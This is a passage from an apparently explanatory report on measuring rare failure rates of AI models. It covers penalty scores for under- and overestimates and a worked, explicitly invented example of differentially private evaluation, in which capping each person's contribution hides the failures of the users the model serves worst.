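An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. By this score, the method that overestimates did better than splitting. When errors in either direction were penalized roughly equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that has an adjustable penalty for underestimates and stays finite when the estimate is zero. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side.

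### Capping each person's contribution

These methods could also reduce the accuracy lost by protecting privacy, because they give the evaluator a failure probability for each person's prompt instead of a single success or failure. None of the studies examines this, so the following example is invented.

An evaluator has one prompt from each of 10,000 people, adds up the prompts' estimated failure probabilities, and publishes the sum with Laplace noise at ε = 1. One person can change the sum by up to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41 expected failures. If the evaluator counts every probability above 0.01 as 0.01, one person can change the sum by at most 0.01, and the noise is 100 times smaller.

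If nobody exceeds the cap, it reduces the number of expected failures needed to keep the noise to 10% of the sum from about 14 to 0.14, which is far below the threshold of 2/ε² that applies to noisy counts. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, the evaluation would need 14,000 people instead of 1.4 million, though variation between prompts would still add error.

The privacy guarantee requires that one person's prompt not affect anyone else's estimate. Angell and colleagues tuned their altered models on 10% of the questions they tested. An evaluator using private prompts would instead have to tune the model on other data, such as public conversations.

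Now suppose the model fails once in 10,000 answers for 9,990 of the people, but half the time for the other ten, perhaps because of how they word their questions.

| | No cap | Cap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, 9,990 people | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected failures, ten people | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1.41 | 0.014 |

With the cap, the published rate is 1.1 failures per 10,000 answers, with almost no noise, but the true rate is 6. The cap removes most of the failures, and those it removes all come from the people for whom the model works worst.

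The evaluator could also publish a noisy count of the people who reached the cap. If that count uses half the privacy budget, its noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, so a group of ten would usually stand out, but a single person for whom the model always fails would remain hidden.
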